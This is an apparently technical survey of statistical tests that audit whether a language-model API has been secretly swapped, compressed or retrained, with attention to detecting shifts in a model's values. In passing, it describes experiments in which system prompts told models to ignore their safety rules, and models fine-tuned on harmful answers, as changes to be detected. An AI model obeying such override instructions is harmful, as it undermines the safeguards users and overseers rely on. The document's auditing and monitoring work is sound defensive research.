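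Hidden instructions were much easier to detect than lower precision. Zhu and colleagues added three system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules. The rank-based test had areas of 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the kernel test and 0.85 to 0.87 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov. They also fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers, and the rank-based test could detect the change within the first pass through the data. The harmful fine-tuning comes closest to a change in values, but the test also detected the harmless fine-tuning, so a rejection doesn't indicate which kind took place.

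Reducing text to a score can also remove trivial differences. In an audit of live services, the kernel test rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time, while the rank-based test rejected it 19 percent of the time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the kernel test's rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

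### Questions with a fixed set of answers

Most commercial models don't have open weights, but a tester can still restrict their answers. In distributional fingerprint auditing, a method by Miao and colleagues, the tester asks a model to pick an item from a short list, such as a letter, a number or a color. Language models are bad at choosing at random. Each tends to pick certain numbers more often, and those numbers differ between models, so the answer frequencies work as a fingerprint.

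They use five such questions, two in Chinese and three in English, and sort every answer into a category by fixed rules, with an extra category for answers that don't follow the instructions. To build the reference fingerprint, they send each question 1,000 times to an endpoint they trust to serve the genuine model, usually the developer's own API, and store the number of answers in each category. To audit another endpoint, they send it each question 50 times, for a total of 250 requests.

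For each question, the auditor compares the two sets of counts with Pearson's chi-squared test. The expected counts are those that would arise if both endpoints shared the pooled frequencies, and the statistic is

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

with the sum running over both endpoints and all categories that occurred. For example, suppose the reference model picks 7 in 400 of 1,000 answers, the tested model picks it in 30 of 50, and the auditor lumps all other numbers together. The statistic is then 7.9 and the p-value 0.005.

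This method uses only text from both endpoints, and the answers are a few tokens long. But it tests each question separately, so the auditor has to reach one decision from five p-values.

### Combining p-values across prompts

If an auditor rejected whenever any of five independent p-values fell below 0.05, identical models would fail 23 percent of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. It is valid however the tests depend on one another, but it uses none of the other p-values.

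Fisher's method uses all the *p*-values. It computes −2 Σ ln *p*ⱼ and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has twice as many degrees of freedom as there are tests. The method requires the tests to be independent, which is doubtful when the same servers answer all the questions within a few minutes.

Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test, which transforms each of the *J* p-values, averages them and transforms the average back:

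*T* = (1/*J*) Σ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)]

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π

The tangent turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0 and a p-value of 0.001 into 318, so a single very small p-value dominates the average. The formula is approximately correct for small combined p-values, even if the tests are dependent.

The rules can lead to quite different conclusions from the same evidence:

| Five p-values | Bonferroni | Fisher | Cauchy |
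|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and four of 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| Five of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.1 |

A tester who expects a change in values should choose the rule for combining p-values before seeing the data, based on how many topics the change is likely to affect. The Cauchy or Bonferroni rule will usually have more power if the model's answers have changed on only one topic out of many. Fisher's method is better if the model has become slightly more permissive on everything, as long as the tests are close to independent.

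Under the Cauchy rule, a single p-value near 1 can cancel strong evidence from all the other prompts, because the tangent goes to minus infinity as *p* approaches 1. Miao and colleagues' published algorithm assigns a p-value of 1 when both endpoints always give the same answer to a question, and it limits only very small p-values. This hardly matters for random numbers, but many models will answer "no" every time to a moral question like "Is torture for fun acceptable?" Leaving out questions on which all the pooled answers agree would avoid these p-values of 1.

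### Results for 240 substitutions

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from 10 families, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several open-weight models. They took each model in turn as the claimed model and secretly replaced it with each of the other 15, giving 240 ordered pairs. They ran 1,000 audits for every pair and for every model against itself.

The average combined p-value was between 0.0001 and 0.001 for most substitutions, and between about 0.5 and 0.6 when a model was compared with itself. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with an average of about 0.005. Because p-values cannot be negative, an average of 0.005 means that at most about a tenth of them can exceed 0.05. At that threshold, the test must have detected even this substitution in at least 90 percent of audits, and most of the others in at least 98 percent.

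Miao and colleagues studied four claimed models in more detail. With 50 answers per question, the audit reached the correct decision more than 99.5 percent of the time, averaged over all 16 models that could be answering. With ten answers per question, it was correct 97.8 percent of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5 percent for GLM-5.3. An audit of 250 requests cost from 0.3 cents for DeepSeek Flash to 4.8 cents for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and building the reference fingerprint cost 6 to 96 cents.

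The auditor can also use the stored fingerprints to help identify a substitute, by picking the candidate whose fingerprint makes the observed counts most probable. In simulations with 15 candidates, this method identified the correct candidate 63 percent of the time with one answer per question and 98 percent with five.

These results are impressive for the price, but the task is easier than the one Zhu and colleagues attempted. All 240 pairs consist of two separately released models, and none compares a model with a compressed or lightly fine-tuned copy of itself. A small change in values would more often come from retraining the same model, and the benchmark does not measure how much retraining changes which numbers a model picks.

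### Token log-probabilities

The probabilities from which a model samples a token are the most sensitive data for detecting small changes to the model. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", request one token of output and record the returned log-probabilities. To compare two endpoints, or one endpoint at two different times, they do this ten times for each.

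The repetition is necessary because the log-probabilities vary slightly between requests, depending on the hardware and on which other users' requests the server is processing at the same time. Chauvin and colleagues average the log-probability of every token that appears in any of the lists over each set of ten. If a token is missing from a list, they give it the lowest value in that list. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and they compute the p-value with a permutation test.

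To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. They report how often an altered model yields a larger statistic than an unaltered one, where 50 percent is equivalent to guessing. The average was 91.5 percent for log-probabilities, 87.8 percent for accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 67.0 percent for the Hamming kernel test. With log-probabilities, they could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. With the kernel test, they could do so only when half of the weights were deleted. They could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. Low-rank fine-tuning, a popular method that changes the weights much less, was hard to detect with any of the tests.

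At GPT-4.1 prices, sampling once an hour for a year would cost 14 cents with this method and 146 dollars with the kernel test. Chauvin and colleagues could therefore afford to follow 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months, and they flagged 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed or explained a change. In at least one case, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a trivial update to the software that converts tokens to text.

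Access limits this test, since only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. For studying values, the bigger problem is that the next token after "x" doesn't express an opinion. A rejection is good evidence that something has changed, and they sensibly recommend using it to trigger a more expensive investigation. But the size of the statistic cannot show whether the change affects the model's judgments, because an update to the server software can also shift the log-probabilities.

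### Linguistic features

Another approach describes each text by a few measurable properties. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, computed features such as word count, vocabulary diversity and sentiment, and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature. Most of their models are old OpenAI systems that are no longer available, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

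To find the smallest detectable change, they mixed texts from text-davinci-003 and its successor, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, in varying proportions. With 11,000 texts in each sample, the word-count test detected a difference of 3 percentage points in the mixture 97 percent of the time and never detected a difference of 2 points. Such a sudden drop is implausible for independent samples and probably occurs because neighboring mixtures shared many texts, so the results may not carry over to fresh samples. Testing all features with a Bonferroni correction reliably detected differences down to 4 points. This is slightly less sensitive than word count alone, but the tester doesn't have to guess the best feature in advance.

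Word count was the best detector but has very little to do with values, so a second experiment is more relevant. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then repeated this with an extra line in the system prompt. The line told the model to ignore what followed, then described it as the "darkest and saddest" language model ever. Average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42, although individual reviews looked much as before. Sentiment also fell, to 0.48, when the line said "brightest and happiest" instead. Both changes had p-values below 10⁻²⁴. A p-value from an omnibus test could not have shown that the "brightest and happiest" line lowered sentiment rather than raising it.

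### Classifiers trained to tell two models apart

All of these methods require the tester to choose a score in advance. A classifier two-sample test learns one from the data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure, which other statisticians had proposed earlier:

1. Label the reference model's completions 0 and the tested model's completions 1, using equal numbers of each.
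2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the completions set aside.

If the two models have the same output distribution, the labels are arbitrary and the classifier can do no better than chance. Its number of correct predictions is then distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same if the accuracy is higher than chance can plausibly explain. The tester measures accuracy on responses held out from training, because a flexible classifier can memorize even arbitrary labels.

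The power depends on how far the true accuracy exceeds one half, written ε, and on the number of held-out completions *n*. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximation

power ≈ Φ[(ε√*n* − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²)]

By this formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60 percent needs about 150 held-out completions for 80 percent power, and one with 55 percent accuracy needs about 620. Small changes in values lead to low accuracies. If the only difference between two models is that one answers yes to a question 57 percent of the time and the other 49 percent, even the best possible classifier is right only 54 percent of the time and would need about 960 held-out completions, in addition to those used for training.

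The completions must be split between training the classifier and testing it, so a more flexible classifier may find a subtler difference but leave fewer completions to confirm it. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticizes classifier tests for this reason and adds that accuracy is a coarse statistic, because it counts a confident prediction the same as a lucky guess. These drawbacks didn't matter much in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments. Their neural network distinguished machine-learning papers on different subjects every time, with roughly 140 to 390 held-out examples, and did at least as well as a standard kernel test in all five comparisons.

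As with the witness function of a kernel test, the tester can read the completions that best distinguish the models, here those the classifier labeled most confidently. With language models, the classifier risks detecting differences in punctuation or favorite phrases long before differences in moral judgments. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to identify which of five language models had written a given text. Zhu and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it needs very many queries and because Cai and colleagues had reported that it fails to detect quantization.

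### Random numbers and euthanasia

Two models could pick random numbers, letters and colors with identical frequencies but give different advice about euthanasia. The fingerprint audit, with its five original questions, would pass the second model about 95 percent of the time regardless of sample size, because its null hypothesis is true when both models answer those five questions in the same way.

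The rank-based test would do little better with ordinary user prompts. If one prompt in a hundred concerned assisted dying, the changed advice would affect only one in a hundred of the test's fractions. Log-probability tracking might well detect the difference if it came from retraining, because even one step of fine-tuning tends to alter the token that follows "x". But the tester would learn only that the models are not identical.

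Now suppose the models give the same advice on euthanasia but pick different numbers. The fingerprint audit correctly rejects almost every time, but someone who only cares about values would be wrong to worry. A provider could easily cause this by adding a hidden instruction about how to choose from lists, and Miao and colleagues often rejected a genuine model after changing its system prompt in similar ways.

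A sensible response is to keep the statistics and change the questions. A tester could ask "Should doctors be allowed to help terminally ill patients die? Answer yes or no" and compare the counts with the same chi-squared test. If the reference model said yes in 600 of 1,000 stored answers, a test with 50 new answers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the true rate from 60 to 40 percent. If this were one of five questions and the answer rates for the other four had not changed, combining the results with the Cauchy rule would lower that chance to roughly 60 percent. Detecting a shift of a few points would take far more than 250 requests. The fingerprint audit needs few requests partly because unrelated models differ so much in their favorite numbers.

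Even a well-chosen question of this kind only measures how a model answers when it has to say yes or no. When a woman describes her mother's illness and asks what to do, the same model might decline to take a side or recommend something that its one-word answer seems to rule out. To compare what models advise in such conversations, a tester has to collect free-text answers and compare their meaning.

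## Comparing responses by meaning instead of wording

"Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give a patient the same advice, but the one-hot kernel gives the pair a score of zero. So does the Hamming kernel if each word is one token, because no word is in the same position in both sentences. Rauba and colleagues use this example to argue that a tester should compare what answers mean, since people who ask a model for a treatment recommendation don't care about the probability of one particular phrasing. Similarly, a model's values probably haven't changed if its moral advice switches from "you shouldn't do this" to "I'd advise against it".

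### The null hypothesis of a semantic test

To compare meanings, a tester needs a rule T that assigns a meaning T(*y*) to every completion *y*. The null hypothesis is then that both models express each meaning equally often:

H₀: P(T(*y*) = *m* | *x*) = Q(T(*y*) = *m* | *x*) for every prompt *x* and meaning *m*

Having the same distribution of meanings, like having the same distribution of behavior scores, is a weaker condition than having the same distribution of text. Two models that give the same advice in different words satisfy it only if T, the function that maps text to meaning, assigns both wordings the same meaning. The permutation test is still valid for this weaker hypothesis if the test statistic depends on the completions only through T, because then only the meanings have to be exchangeable.

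The choice of T therefore determines what counts as a difference. If T is too fine, it separates paraphrases and the test again compares wording, while a T that is too coarse assigns the same meaning to answers that the tester wants to tell apart. A refusal score, for instance, assigns only two meanings, so it cannot distinguish a model that approves of euthanasia from one that condemns it.

### Embeddings, groups and labels

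The most common choice for T is an embedding. A separate model converts each text into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and places texts with similar meanings close together. Testers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They can use it as the kernel in the MMD, or they can compute the energy distance:

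energy distance = 2 × E‖*u* − *v*‖ − E‖*u* − *u*′‖ − E‖*v* − *v*′‖

Here *u* and *u*′ are the embeddings of two completions from the reference model, *v* and *v*′ are those of two completions from the tested model, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula has the same three terms as the MMD, with the signs reversed because it uses distances instead of similarities.

The choice between the MMD and the energy distance can matter when comparing the values that models express. With cosine similarity as the kernel, the MMD depends only on each model's average embedding. Suppose the reference model argues strongly for assisted dying half the time and strongly against it the other half, while the tested model always takes a position in the middle. The two averages may be nearly the same, which would make the MMD close to zero. The energy distance would show a clear difference because the reference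 model's answers are more spread out than the tested model's. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel would also detect the difference.

Rauba and colleagues assume that embeddings preserve meaning. If people judge two pairs of answers to be equally similar, the distance between embeddings should be the same for both pairs. Under this assumption, perfect paraphrases would have identical embeddings, but real embedding models are unlikely to achieve that. Suppose one model always answers with the first sentence about radiation therapy, another always answers with the second, and the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Answers from the same model then have a similarity of 1, and answers from different models have a similarity of 0.97. The MMD is small but not zero, so with enough samples the test will reject because of wording alone. Here, four completions from each model are enough to reject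 at the 5 percent level, because each model's answers never vary. Rauba and colleagues write that a rejection implies a detectable shift in meaning, but this is true only to the extent that their assumption holds.

A second option is to group answers that have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues do this in semantic entropy, a method for measuring how uncertain a model is about a question. A language model judges whether each pair of answers entail each other, meaning that anyone who accepts either one must also accept the other. Answers that do so go in the same group. The two sentences about radiation therapy would then count as exactly the same, and the tester could compare the two models' counts in each group with a chi-squared or permutation test.

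Grouping works best for short answers, because long ones nearly always contain some detail that the others lack, and one extra detail can put two answers in different groups. For example, "Doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die if two of them agree" entails that doctors should sometimes be allowed to do so, but not the reverse, so the two statements are grouped separately. If every answer ends up in its own group, the test can never reject, as with the one-hot kernel. The tester could first have a model reduce each answer to a one-sentence recommendation, though the summaries may contain errors. A language model's entailment judgments are also not always consistent, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. The tester should therefore shuffle the answers from both models together before grouping them. Otherwise the groups may depend on which model wrote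 which answer, and the permutation test is no longer valid.

The third option is to give each answer a label such as "permissible", "impermissible" or "takes no side". The labels can come from human coders or from a judge, which is a language model given labeling instructions. A label can measure exactly the property the tester cares about, and the labels can be compared using the tests for fixed choices. This method assumes that the label depends on the position an answer takes and that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both models. The "takes no side" label is useful because a forced choice between yes and no would hide the change if a model stopped giving verdicts.

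### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues built their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, on embeddings. They designed it mainly to find out whether a change in the prompt alters a model's answers, but they also use it to compare models. For two models it works like this:

1. Draw *k* completions from the reference model and *k* from the tested model.
2. Embed them all and compute the cosine similarity of every pair within the reference sample.
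3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair that has one completion from each model.
4. Measure how much the distribution of similarities from step 2 differs from the one in step 3. Call the result ω.
5. Compute the p-value with a permutation test that reshuffles the completions and repeats steps 2 to 4 each time.

For step 4, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If W is the histogram of similarities within the reference sample, B the histogram between the models, and M the average of the two, then

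ω = ½ Σ W ln(W/M) + ½ Σ B ln(B/M)

where each sum runs over the bins of the histogram. The divergence is zero if the histograms are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2, if they don't overlap at all. The tester needs bins because exact similarities almost never coincide, and without bins every comparison would give the maximum.

With 20 completions per model, the first histogram contains 190 similarities and the second contains 400, all from just 40 completions. Step 5 therefore shuffles the completions, not the similarities.

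Embedding the answers adds little to the cost. Rauba and colleagues list January 2025 prices of 2 to 13 cents per million tokens, so a tester could embed 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each for 4 to 26 cents.

### A medical question in eight roles

In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked several models a healthcare question, then asked it again with an instruction to play a role. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and four others to change them: comedian, robot from the future, child, and reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

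GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 roughly fit this expectation. No medical role had a significant effect on either model, but two non-medical roles did on GPT-4 and three did on GPT-3.5. Llama-3.1 8B shows the pattern about as clearly as GPT-3.5, with three significant effects, all from non-medical roles, although Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models show no such pattern. Gemma-2 9B showed the opposite pattern, with significant effects from three medical roles and none from the others.

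The values of ω are difficult to interpret without their p-values. For GPT-4, ω was 0.22 for the doctor (not significant) and 0.28 for the reviewer (significant). Two samples from the same distribution would also differ somewhat, so a value around 0.2 may mean no change. The results also varied irregularly with prompt length. At 600 tokens, three medical roles had significant effects but the comedian did not. At 800 and 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect.

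Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment with other distance measures and embedding models. They also tried BLEU, an older score that counts the short word sequences two texts share. The number of significant effects depended heavily on these choices:

| Method | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 2 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 3 |
| Energy distance | 4 | 4 |
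| Three other embedding models, each | 4 | 4 |
| BLEU instead of embeddings | 1 | 3 |

The paper describes the significance of the effects as comparatively consistent across distance measures, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence probably has low power because it ignores the order of the bins. A small shift in similarity counts as much as a large one if both move the same share of pairs into new bins. The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order because it measures how far the similarities would have to move to turn one histogram into the other.

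An instruction to act as a nurse may well change a model's advice a little, or only its tone. The experiment did not independently check whether the advice changed, so the significant results for the four medical roles cannot be called false alarms. The effect sizes are more informative than the p-values. With cosine similarity, the energy distance was 0.01 for all four medical roles and the robot, 0.05 for the reviewer, 0.11 for the comedian and 0.14 for the child.

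In another case study, they kept the prompt fixed and compared several models with GPT-4. Only SmolLM's and Llama-3.1's answers differed significantly from GPT-4's. The other models may have given similar advice, but it is equally plausible that the test lacked the power to detect differences, since Gao and colleagues could distinguish most models by their raw text.

### How one similarity per pair can hide a change of position

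The method compares similarities within the reference sample with similarities between the two models' samples, but ignores similarities within the tested model's sample. For some shifts in the tested model's output distribution, the two sets of similarities being compared have the same distribution, so the method cannot detect the shift however many samples it uses.

Take a question on which every answer says either yes or no, and suppose that any two answers with the same verdict have a similarity of 1 and any two with opposite verdicts have 0.8. The reference model says yes with probability *p* and the tested model with probability *q*. Two answers from the reference model agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and one answer from each model agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The difference is

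(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

If the reference model is evenly split, *p* is 0.5 and the difference is zero for every value of *q*. The two histograms would then match, apart from sampling noise, even if the tested model always answered yes or always answered no. If it always answers yes, the test's power is little more than 20 percent by a rough calculation, however many completions the tester collects. A test on the verdicts themselves would detect this change more than 99 percent of the time with 20 answers from each model.

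An exact even split is rare, but the problem fades only gradually as the split becomes less even. If the reference model says yes 60 percent of the time and the tested model 80 percent, two answers from the reference model agree 52 percent of the time, and one answer from each model agree 56 percent of the time. A 20-point change in the verdicts changes the similarity by only 4 points. The statistic is weakest on moral dilemmas where a model gives mixed answers, which are also the ones most likely to reveal a small change in its values.

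Rauba and colleagues reduce each pair of answers to one number because estimating a full distribution in so many dimensions is impractical, and because most of what an embedding records is irrelevant if the aim is only to measure how far the answers have moved. Both reasons are fair, but neither justifies leaving out the similarities among the tested model's own answers. If the tester adds these and uses the MMD formula, the result in this example is proportional to (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if the models answer yes equally often. The tester already has the embeddings needed to calculate the extra similarities.

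### Entropy, nearest neighbors and learned kernels

Newer tests for text avoid this weakness, though each has blind spots of its own. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity*, compare how predictable two collections of documents are. They set aside part of each collection and train one small language model on the two parts together. Then they use it to compute the average surprise per word, the negative logarithm of the word's probability, for each remaining document. If μ̂ is the mean surprise in a collection, σ̂² its variance across documents and *n* the number of documents, the statistic is

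Λ = (μ̂_A − μ̂_B) / √(σ̂²_A/*n*_A + σ̂²_B/*n*_B)

and follows a standard normal curve under the null hypothesis. (The two-sided p-value is 2[1 − Φ(|Λ|)]. The paper's algorithm omits the 2, which would double the rate of false alarms.) Because the training documents no longer count in the test, Xu and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random splits and combine the p-values.

One experiment applied the test to news articles about world affairs, sports, business and technology. With 100 articles from each of two topics, the test detected the difference 90 to 99.9 percent of the time when it used the Cauchy rule to combine p-values. An MMD test on word counts detected it 25 to 71 percent of the time, and a classifier test 10 to 23 percent. But when both samples came from the same topic, the Cauchy version still reported a difference 6 to 7 percent of the time, and 8 to 10 percent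 with 500 articles per sample. A more conservative rule for combining the p-values lowered this false positive rate to between 2 and 5 percent, and with 100 articles per sample it still detected real differences 80 to 99 percent of the time.

News topics differ in vocabulary as well as in meaning, so these results don't show that the test would detect a change of opinion. The test's formal null hypothesis is only that the two collections have the same average surprise. Suppose the reference model answers "Lying is wrong" 80 percent of the time and "Lying is fine" 20 percent of the time, and the tested model does the reverse. A language model trained on equal numbers of responses from each assigns both answers the same probability. The average surprise is therefore the same for both models, and the test has no power to detect the reversal.

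*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the embeddings from both samples, finds the *k* nearest neighbors of each reference text, and counts how many of those neighbors are also reference texts. If the distributions are equal, the expected count is *k* × *n*₁(*n*₁ − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *n*₁ is the number of reference texts and *n* the total. With 100 texts in each sample and one neighbor per text, that is 49.7. A much higher count indicates that the reference texts tend to be closer to each other than to texts from the other sample.

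Zakharov and colleagues compared abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, and most of the tests they tried rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. Since a person and a language model can report the same finding in an abstract, this suggests that the embeddings record style as well as meaning, although the content of the two sets may also have differed. The normal approximation for ASK-NN didn't reliably keep false alarms at 5 percent, so they recommend computing the p-value by shuffling the labels.

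In simulations with 250 points per sample, ASK-NN was the best of five tests when the tested sample was more spread out than the reference sample. It is likely to do badly in the opposite case. In high dimensions, points from the more varied sample tend to have their nearest neighbors in the tighter one. If the reference model is more varied, its count will fall, but the test rejects only when the count is high. The test could therefore miss a tested model that has narrowed from a range of opinions to a single one. A tester can guard against this by running the test again with the models swapped and correcting for having run two tests.

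A tester can also use the data to choose which features of a text the kernel compares. In *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes*, Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to find the features that maximize the test's power, then run the test on data the network hasn't seen. Their task is harder than comparing two models, because they estimate a treatment's effect from records in which some people were more likely to receive it than others, and they must correct for that. A tester who sends the same prompts to both models doesn't need the correction.

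In the text experiments, a language model wrote positive, neutral or negative versions of notes or reviews. The treatment made both extremes more common, so the average tone stayed about the same. With samples of 1,500 texts, the learned kernel detected the effect 81 percent of the time for cancer notes, 45 percent for movie reviews and 94 percent for general clinical notes, with false alarm rates between 5 and 6 percent. Ordinary Gaussian kernels on the same tokens did worse in all three cases, though the gap was smaller for movie reviews.

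The cancer notes also show that a good label can greatly reduce the number of notes needed. Given how Leman and colleagues generated the data, about 71 percent of notes would describe a stable disease without treatment and about 48 percent with it. If treatment were random and each note had a correct label, a test would need about 70 notes per group to detect this difference with 80 percent power. The learned kernel had similar power with 1,500 notes, although it used part of them for training and had to correct for unequal treatment.

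### Opposite verdicts and changes of tone

Consider three answers to a question about assisted dying:

- I believe it is wrong for doctors to help terminally ill patients die
- I believe it is right for doctors to help terminally ill patients die
- Honestly? Nope, doctors shouldn't be doing that

The first and third answers agree, and the second contradicts them. An embedding can easily place the first answer closer to the second than to the third, because the first two share a topic, a tone and all but one word. Placing opposing answers to the same question close together is sensible for most uses of embeddings, such as finding documents on a subject.

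Suppose a model gives two kinds of answers whose embeddings lie a distance *d* apart. If the share of one kind changes by Δ, the average embedding moves by Δ × *d*, and the MMD with a cosine kernel is the square of that. As a made-up example, suppose opposite verdicts in the same tone are 0.2 apart, while a formal and a chatty answer with the same verdict are 0.8 apart. A 20-point change in verdicts then gives an MMD of 0.0016, and a 20-point change in tone gives 0.0256, which is 16 times as much. A 5-point change in tone has the same effect on the statistic as a 20-point change in verdicts. Ordinary variation in tone also adds noise, which makes the change in verdicts harder to detect.

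The role-playing experiment may be an example. The child and the comedian had by far the largest energy distances, and a model playing either role is likely to write in a very different style. The distances can't show whether the medical advice also changed.

A tester can check beforehand whether an embedding suits the question by running the test on answers that express the same verdict in different tones and on answers that express opposite verdicts in the same tone. In a second case study, Rauba and colleagues altered descriptions of heart patients in ways that should not affect the recommendation, such as the patient's name, and in ways that should, such as a diagnosis of diabetes. They measured how often the test rejected in each case and used these rates to compare the models that gave the advice, but a tester could also use them to choose between embeddings. If the embedding mostly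 reflects tone, labels are the better choice.

### Errors in a judge's labels

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful. Suppose it has to decide whether each answer approves of assisted dying. Its sensitivity *s* is the share of approving answers that it labels as approving, and its specificity *c* is the share of all other answers that it labels correctly. If a model really approves with probability *p*, the share of its answers that the judge labels as approving is

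*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *c*) + (*s* + *c* − 1)*p*

As long as *s* and *c* are the same for both models, the first term cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other, so the measured difference equals the true difference times *s* + *c* − 1. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, this factor is 0.8. If the models approve 50 and 60 percent of the time, the judge labels 50 and 58 percent of their responses as approvals, which reduces the 10-point difference to 8 points.

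Errors of this kind reduce power but do not cause false alarms, since a true difference of zero remains zero. To detect the change from 50 to 60 percent with 80 percent power, a tester with perfect labels needs about 385 answers per model, and one with this judge needs about 605. If the tester knows *s* and *c*, dividing the observed difference by 0.8 gives an unbiased estimate of the true difference, but it doesn't restore the lost power because it widens the confidence interval by the same factor.

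The same judge is much worse for rare behavior. Suppose a model encourages a dangerous plan in 1 percent of its answers and a new version does so in 2 percent. The judge would flag 10.8 and 11.6 percent of answers, and most of those flags would be false positives. Detecting the difference would then take about 24,000 answers per version, compared with about 2,300 if the labels had no errors. High specificity is essential here, and the tester could improve it by having people review every answer the judge flags.

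A judge that reacts to style is a more serious problem, because its error rates can then differ between the models. Suppose the tested model writes in a warmer tone and the judge tends to read warmth as approval. For this model, its sensitivity rises to 95 percent but its specificity drops to 80 percent, while both remain at 90 percent for the reference model:

| True approval, reference and tested | Judge's errors | Approval according to the labels |
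|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | Same for both models | 50% and 58% |
| 50% and 50% | Affected by warm tone | 50% and 57.5% |
| 50% and 40% | Affected by warm tone | 50% and 50% |

In the second row, the judge creates a 7.5-point difference between two models with the same views. A permutation test cannot prevent this because the labels do have different distributions, and more answers make the test more likely to reject. In the third row, the labels show no difference despite a true fall of 10 points.

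Hiding the models' names from the judge is sensible, but it doesn't help if the style itself causes the errors. Another model could rewrite all the answers in a neutral tone before the judge sees them, though this might change some verdicts. The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them, and then estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model. This takes a fair amount of labeling, because with 100 approving answers from a model, an estimated sensitivity of 90 percent has a standard error of 3 points, and the difference between 90 and 95 percent in the example could easily go unnoticed. People can also misread a warm tone, so they need written rules about what counts as approval.

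## How temperature and serving conditions change the comparison

Temperature matters more to a comparison than any other decoding setting because it determines how often a model's less likely answers appear. The way a provider runs a model can also change its answers, even when the weights stay the same.

### Temperature zero and rare answers

Before it produces a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities at temperature *T*:

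*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A small *T* magnifies the differences between logits, so the most likely token gets a larger share of the probability. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the largest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

If two models give the same answers at temperature 0, this shows only that they agree on the most likely token at each step. If one model says yes to a moral question 51 percent of the time at temperature 1 and another says yes 99 percent of the time, both always say yes at temperature 0. Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a difference. A drop in a model's yes rate from 55 to 45 percent at temperature 1 becomes a drop from 100 percent to zero at temperature 0.

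The choice of a positive temperature affects a test's statistical power but not its null hypothesis. Changing the temperature from 1 to *T* raises every next-token probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. This step is reversible, so two models whose next-token probabilities always match at one positive temperature also match at all others.

Lowering the temperature can greatly reduce a test's power to detect changes in rare answers. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and picks the dangerous one 1 percent of the time at temperature 1, which is odds of 1 to 99. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 1 to 9,801, so the rate falls to about 0.01 percent. If a new version picks the dangerous answer 2 percent of the time at temperature 1, its rate at temperature 0.5 is about 0.04 percent. Detecting the difference between the versions with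 80 percent power takes about 2,300 completions per version at temperature 1 and about 41,000 at temperature 0.5.

This calculation assumes that a single alternative has the remaining 99 percent of the probability. If a hundred tokens are equally likely, changing the temperature doesn't change their probabilities. The calculation also applies only to a choice made in a single token. In a long answer, or when a model reasons in writing before giving a verdict, the temperature affects every token, and no simple formula converts a verdict's rate at one temperature into its rate at another.

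### How much one answer reveals about a small change

Low temperatures don't always reduce power. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) derives how well the best possible test can detect a tiny change in a model's weights from the first token of its answers.

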